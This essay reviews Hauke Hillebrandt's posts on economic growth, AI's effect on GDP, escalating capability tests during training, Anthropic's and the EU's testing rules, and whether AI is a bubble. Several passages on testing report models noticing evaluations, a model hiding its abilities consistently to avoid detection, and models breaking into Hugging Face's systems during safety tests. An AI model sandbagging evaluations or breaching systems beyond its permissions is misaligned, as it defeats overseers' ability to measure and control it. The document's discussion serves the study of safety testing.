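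The table's relevance depends on how long ordinary growth lasts. Hillebrandt writes that experts see more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, which leaves a 50% chance of none until 2060. His footnote for "experts" leads to one public prediction by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy.

By these odds, ordinary growth has at least a 50% chance of lasting until 2050, because if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2060, it won't have arrived by 2050 either. Hillebrandt could therefore have made a stronger claim for his table. But one person's prediction is weak evidence, and it could quickly become outdated if AI takes over much of AI research. Such a takeover would be the strong half of his loop, and it doesn't depend on India or China getting richer first.

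Hillebrandt also uses his projections to describe the world in the lead-up to transformative AI. If that period lasts only a few years, projected incomes for 2050 are almost no use for describing it.

### How much growth AI adds

Hillebrandt cites estimates of AI's effect that are hard to compare because they measure different things. He writes that AI may raise the US growth rate by 0.6 to 3.6% until 2040. The closest range in his source, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, is 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year, but that range is for labour productivity and covers all automation technologies together. Generative AI alone could enable growth of 0.1 to 0.6% a year.

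He also says AI may increase "annual global GDP by 7%", a figure from the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani. This is an increase in the size of GDP, not in its growth rate. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the two economists' 2023 report as forecasting 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, they estimate a boost to US growth of 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

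The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu makes the sceptical estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, and gets a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16% over ten years, or up to 1.56% if firms invest as they did after earlier waves of automation. Hillebrandt's figure of 1.7% is slightly higher. Acemoglu then assumes that AI saves only about a quarter as much on tasks that are hard to learn, which caps the productivity gain at 0.53%.

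The method is transparent, but its results depend heavily on the assumptions used. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) adapted it with different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and found that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, several times Acemoglu's estimate. The method also counts only savings on particular tasks. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute study thought AI could add most to growth through scientific research, which this method captures badly.

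Hillebrandt also reports that many top economists expect AI to raise incomes substantially, perhaps more than the internet did. His source is a Clark Center poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, on growth rates 10 to 30 years ahead. Acemoglu answered that he was uncertain.

All of these are forecasts. Goldman Sachs did not expect AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP until 2027. Slow growth before then would fit the modest estimates but would be poor evidence against explosive growth, which would require AI to do most of the work in the economy.

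### Can people gain faster while growth slows?

Hillebrandt argues that wellbeing can rise faster even if percentage growth falls. His first reason is that the yearly gain in dollars is getting bigger. After inflation, Americans gained about $600 a year in the 1960s and $900 a year in the 2010s.

This works only if an extra dollar keeps most of its value as people get richer. On the logarithmic scale used in the debate over the growth essay, wellbeing rises with the percentage gain in income. A gain of $900 on an income of $60,000 is 1.5%. A gain of $600 would be a smaller percentage only if Americans in the 1960s had incomes of more than $40,000 each in today's money, and they had much less.

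A commenter pointed out that the argument holds only if extra money loses value more slowly than on the logarithmic scale, and asked for evidence. Economists measure how quickly extra money loses value with η (eta), which is 1 on the logarithmic scale and lower if the loss is slower. The commenter quoted an estimate of about 1.5 and noted that GiveWell uses 1.59, which suggest that the loss is faster. At those values a second doubling of income adds less wellbeing than the first, so growth in wellbeing slows even more than percentage growth in income. The commenter first read this correctly as evidence against Hillebrandt, then apologized and called it evidence in his favour. Hillebrandt replied that he had meant only that the dollar gains can grow, and that the point about wellbeing might fail for some values of η.

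His second reason is better. An extra $1,000 adds about ten times as much to wellbeing where people have $10,000 as where they have $100,000, so world GDP understates the benefit of growth in poor countries. But wellbeing still doesn't speed up in his own table, where India's growth per person falls from about 5% a year in the 2020s to 3.5% in the following two decades, and China's falls from 3.6% to 2.4%.

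Another commenter raised the issue of animal suffering. People eat more meat as they get richer, so growth probably increases animal suffering at first, though it might also make it peak sooner and decline faster afterwards. Hillebrandt agreed that this was a problem and suggested research into alternative proteins. That research would reduce the harm, but his table still includes only the gains to humans.

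A reader objected on LessWrong that GDP misses the changes that matter most. Statisticians value past output at recent prices, so anything that becomes very cheap almost vanishes from GDP. Transistors have become perhaps a trillion times cheaper since 1960, but this barely shows in measured growth. Hillebrandt answered that GDP is imperfect but still predicts welfare very well across countries. That is true at a single point in time, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about change over time. The objection is relevant to AI because AI could make many services almost free.

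### Jobs and wages

Hillebrandt seems to have written very little about how AI will affect jobs and wages. His post mentions the subject only in its further reading, which lists a podcast with the economist Michael Webb on whether AI will cause job losses and lower incomes. This matters because he uses GDP per capita to picture how ordinary people will live, and most of them depend on wages.

The economist Philip Trammell worked through the extreme case in 2025, in which AI and robots can produce everything more cheaply than people can. Output would rise enormously, and workers' share of it would shrink. The wage depends on both, so it could go either way. In the simplest version, output is

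Y = AK + BL,

where K is capital, including robots, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. One more worker adds B, and that is the wage, however many robots there are. If people and machines still complement each other a little, wages rise.

Wages fall if robots compete with workers for something scarce, such as land. With Y = √(AK + BL), each new robot reduces how much another worker can add to output, and the wage falls towards zero. Wages can also fall if investors move their capital from tools that help workers to machines that work alone. Trammell thinks competition for scarce resources has a weak effect at present because natural resources earn only a small share of output. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, sets out nearly the same conditions but finds them fairly plausible.

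Trammell guesses that most people would eventually live on investments or redistribution, whatever happened to wages. GDP per capita could then be enormous while a typical household's income depended on what it owned or what the government paid it, and Hillebrandt's rule of dividing by three would no longer work.

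## Growing compute: when to test models and whether the spending pays

The computing power used for the leading AI models is multiplying, while economies grow by a few per cent a year. Hillebrandt asked in 2023 how often developers should test such models during training, and in 2025 whether AI companies could earn back what they spend on the models.

In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed that developers test a model increasingly often as its training uses more compute, so that they notice dangerous abilities in time to stop. He says ideas from Lucius Bushnaq, David Manheim, Gavin Leech and Davidad inspired the proposal.

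### Effective compute

Compute alone understates how fast AI improves, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Effective compute is compute multiplied by that gain. Hillebrandt writes that training compute roughly doubles every year and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. Over twelve months the algorithms contribute a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, so effective compute grows each year by a factor of

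2 × 2^(12/9) ≈ 5.

In an earlier draft he posted in *Hauke Hillebrandt's Shortform*, compute doubled every six months, which gives a factor of 10. Over three years, the first rate gives a 128-fold increase and the second a 1,024-fold increase.

Hillebrandt worried that companies could soon train models with far more compute than before. He wrote that Nvidia would sell over a million of its new H100 chips a year, and that these could train GPT-4 more than 100,000 times a year. But he also wrote that 1,000 of the chips could train it once in a year, which means a million could train it only about 1,000 times. Even with the corrected figure, companies could train much larger models.

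### The testing schedule

Developers can measure compute exactly, but they can't predict how much a new algorithm or dataset will help. Hillebrandt therefore wants them to try new methods on a small training run first and pause, for example at 10^19 operations (individual calculations), to see how good the model is. If the model is already much better than the best previous one, big jumps lie ahead and the developer should stop.

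That alarm would almost never go off, because GPT-4 took about two million times as many operations (roughly 2 × 10^25, by Epoch AI's estimate). A more useful version in the draft compares the new model with the old one at a similarly early stage.

The easiest thing to measure is a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Abilities such as answering exam questions or deceiving people are harder to test. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but an ability can seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how researchers score it. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. A test that gives credit for each digit would show steady progress.

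Hillebrandt credits Manheim with the point that some abilities emerge late in training, so he wants developers to test a model more often as it approaches the level of the last frontier model. After 10^22 operations, he says, they should "exponentially shorten the testing intervals". He wants training to stop automatically if a test shows a sudden jump or suggests that the model will end up far ahead of existing ones, and never to go past 10^26 operations. He thought models might beat the best humans at that point on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

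Hillebrandt doesn't give the first interval or say how fast the intervals should shrink. If each were half as long as the one before, they could never add up to more than twice the first. A run of 10^26 operations would then need a first interval covering at least half the run, with no test during it. A workable schedule needs intervals that shrink more slowly and have a minimum length.

The fixed limits are a bigger problem. Hillebrandt argues that algorithms matter as much as compute, yet he sets both limits in raw operations. By his own figures, a run of 10^26 operations achieves 16 times as much after three years of better algorithms, so the cap gets looser every year.

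Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Hillebrandt suggests a statistical correction for this, but he doesn't say what has to happen before a stopped run may continue.

### What companies and the EU require

In September 2023, six weeks after Hillebrandt's post, Anthropic (2023) published a rule of its own, promising to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Because the rule counts effective compute, better algorithms bring the next test forward.

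The two schedules differ most near the end of training. Going from 10^22 to 10^26 operations is a 10,000-fold increase, so testing at every fourfold increase would mean six tests if algorithms stayed the same. But if a company trains at a steady speed, the last fourfold increase takes up three quarters of the run. Hillebrandt would put most of the tests there, while under Anthropic's rule there might be none unless that stretch lasted more than three months.

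Anthropic covered the gap with a safety margin. It aimed to make its tests sensitive enough to flag a model that still needed about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that just passes one test can then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the danger level. This provides much of the protection of frequent testing at a lower cost, as long as the company can tell roughly where the danger begins. Anthropic said that if a test flagged a model, it would pause training until it had the necessary safeguards. It also considered testing at every doubling once models became riskier, which is close to Hillebrandt's idea.

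Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the fourfold rule. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

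When progress speeds up, more of it happens between tests scheduled at fixed intervals. In an example in the 2026 policy, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and its ninefold growth in six months would exceed the old safety margin. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for such an acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. The extra analyses should catch some of the largest jumps, but Anthropic itself decides which models are significantly more capable.

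The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" and complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. This matches Hillebrandt's principle, but the code does not use his schedule. He also wanted governments to make the tests mandatory for everyone. But companies may ignore the code if they can show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules only in August 2026.

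### Who pays for the tests?

Cost is the main objection to Hillebrandt's schedule. Measuring loss takes little compute, but he labelled tests of real abilities "costly" in his draft. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a half-trained model may look weaker than it is, so a serious test probably requires fine-tuning it first, which takes time. If each test used 1% of the training budget for fine-tuning, six tests would add 6% to the cost of training a model and fifty would add 50%.

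Hillebrandt suggested working out whether loss can predict abilities, and having the best existing model examine the new one. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how AI companies should test their models, recommends a related approach, which is to run the tests on smaller models and forecast the results for larger ones from their effective compute. The most practical saving is to run cheap tests often and expensive ones only when the cheap ones raise concern. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this, and the EU's lighter tests follow similar reasoning.

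The cost problem has got worse since then. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that larger tests use more and more compute. One testing company was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, which would require buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested. Hillebrandt hoped that a sudden change in scores would expose a model that was hiding its abilities, but a model that hides them consistently would produce no such change.

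Recent events support him on timing, though. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a badly aligned model will do harm during training or internal tests, so testing it just before release is too late.

Hillebrandt wanted governments to subsidize the tests and ideally to run them. Earlier that summer he had welcomed Britain's £100 million taskforce on AI, although the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it the job of "accelerating the UK's capability". Critics on LessWrong called the plan safety-washing. Hillebrandt agreed that the announcement read that way and wanted supporters to press the government to spend the money on safety. If the money went to building more powerful AI instead, he added, it would equal only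 about 0.5% of that year's investment in the leading AI companies. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, so he was right to see an opportunity. His November 2023 post on the Bletchley Declaration only summarizes and reprints it.

### Is AI a bubble?

In the testing post, Hillebrandt already doubted that running the best models would pay. He estimated a daily cost of $100 million for ChatGPT, assuming that it cost 10 cents per 1,000 words and had 100 million users who could each read 100,000 words a day. Those numbers give $1 billion, but hardly anyone reads that much from a chatbot.

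Hillebrandt (2025) returned to the problem in June with *Try o3-pro in ChatGPT for $1 (is AI a bubble?)*. The post also advertises a discounted ChatGPT trial, which he presents as an example of investors paying for user growth.

Hillebrandt begins with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It is expensive, but a company pays for it once and can spread the cost over all its users. He thought that by 2025, models with about ten times GPT-4's compute hadn't improved enough to justify another tenfold increase. So companies had turned to inference, the computing needed to answer each query. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, often worked for ten minutes on a single question.

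A simple formula shows why this matters. If a company has N users who each pay p and cost c to serve, and it spends F on training, its profit is

N × (p − c) − F.

When c is close to zero, every paying customer helps to recover F. But once each free user costs a noticeable amount, attracting more of them increases the loss. This is why Hillebrandt cared so much about who was paying. He counted 11.5 million subscribers among ChatGPT's first 200 million weekly users, but only 3.5 million more after the next 200 million joined, so the share of new users who subscribed fell from almost 6% to under 2%. He thought many of the newcomers lived in poorer countries or had opened several free accounts.

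His own list weakens the evidence for this trend. A month later, ChatGPT had another 100 million users and 5 million more subscribers, so the ratio of new subscribers to new users was 5% again. The method also assumes that all new subscribers are new users, though some may have used the free version for a year before they paid.

Hillebrandt expected customers to switch whenever a competitor offered a better or cheaper model. People stay on social networks because their friends are there, but chatbot users don't have that reason to stay. He predicted that language models would become interchangeable, like public utilities, and that competition would drive down profits.

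He then asked what it would take to earn $10 billion a year. Besides very large government contracts, he listed two ways to get there:

4 million professional seats × $2,500 = $10 billion,

40 million subscriptions × $250 = $10 billion.

He concluded that this "seems unrealistic", though a few lines earlier he had accepted that $11 billion in 2025 was possible. But a company can combine sources of income. The 20 million subscribers he counted would bring in $4.8 billion a year at $20 a month, almost half the target. He also left out developers who pay to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

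### The replies

A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that OpenAI had already reported $10 billion in annualized revenue, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure excluded Microsoft's licence fees and large one-off deals, and was about triple the previous year's. Cheap trials couldn't explain it, because OpenAI had only about 3 million business subscribers. The commenter thought Hillebrandt had read too much into the free users. OpenAI had made it easier to sign up, which lowers the share who pay but doesn't reduce revenue.

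Another commenter on LessWrong objected to the claim about pre-training. Some 2024 models had already used more compute than GPT-4, and the newest ones had used only three to five times as much as those. A 2,000-fold increase over GPT-4 between 2022 and 2028 was technically and financially possible. That would take about five to seven increases of three to five times each, so one disappointing result is weak evidence about their combined effect. The commenter also thought that the potential of larger models would show only after companies had trained them to reason at length.

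However, the same reply made the financial problem look bigger. Hillebrandt had written about spending $1 billion on the next round of pre-training, but a company first has to build the data centre. According to the commenter, the leading training systems of 2024 had cost $5 billion to $7 billion, and those under construction for 2026 would cost $35 billion to $45 billion.

### Revenue, progress and the risk of a crash

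The revenue test was wrong when he published it, and it looks worse given the $100 billion a year in revenue that Benjamin Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) explains why the small number of paying consumers was a poor guide to demand. Most people never wanted to pay for AI, but companies pay for software that makes their staff more productive. One employee can now direct several agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks and check their own work, so demand can grow quickly without many new users.

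Agents also weaken his claim that models are interchangeable. Stratechery argues that an agent depends on how well the model works with the software that controls it, which makes the model harder to replace. Microsoft, for example, had wanted the freedom to swap models, but it built its Copilot Cowork agent around Anthropic's product. This is one company's choice, and competitors may still catch up. For now, two companies with that much revenue fit his 2023 forecast of a concentrated market better than his comparison with utilities.

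Hillebrandt's belief that progress was slowing was more understandable. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, says it was reasonable to think in the summer of 2025 that some progress had stalled, but by March 2026 he took the prospect of AI automating research more seriously. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. This doesn't prove that pre-training had kept its value, since much of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning. Hillebrandt correctly saw the shift towards inference, but he mistakenly treated it mainly as a cost when it also made the models far more useful.

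Nothing has refuted Hillebrandt's warning of a crash, partly because he gave no date or size for one. Fast-growing revenue makes a collapse in demand less likely, but it doesn't show that investors will get their money back. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures.

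At 5%, the interest on $300 billion of bonds would be $15 billion a year. The cloud companies can afford that if AI developers keep renting more computing power, but if growth falls short of their plans, they could lose money on data centres even while AI revenue rises. A crash would also make the next generation of models harder to finance, so Hillebrandt's warning still matters for forecasts of AI progress, even though OpenAI passed his revenue test.
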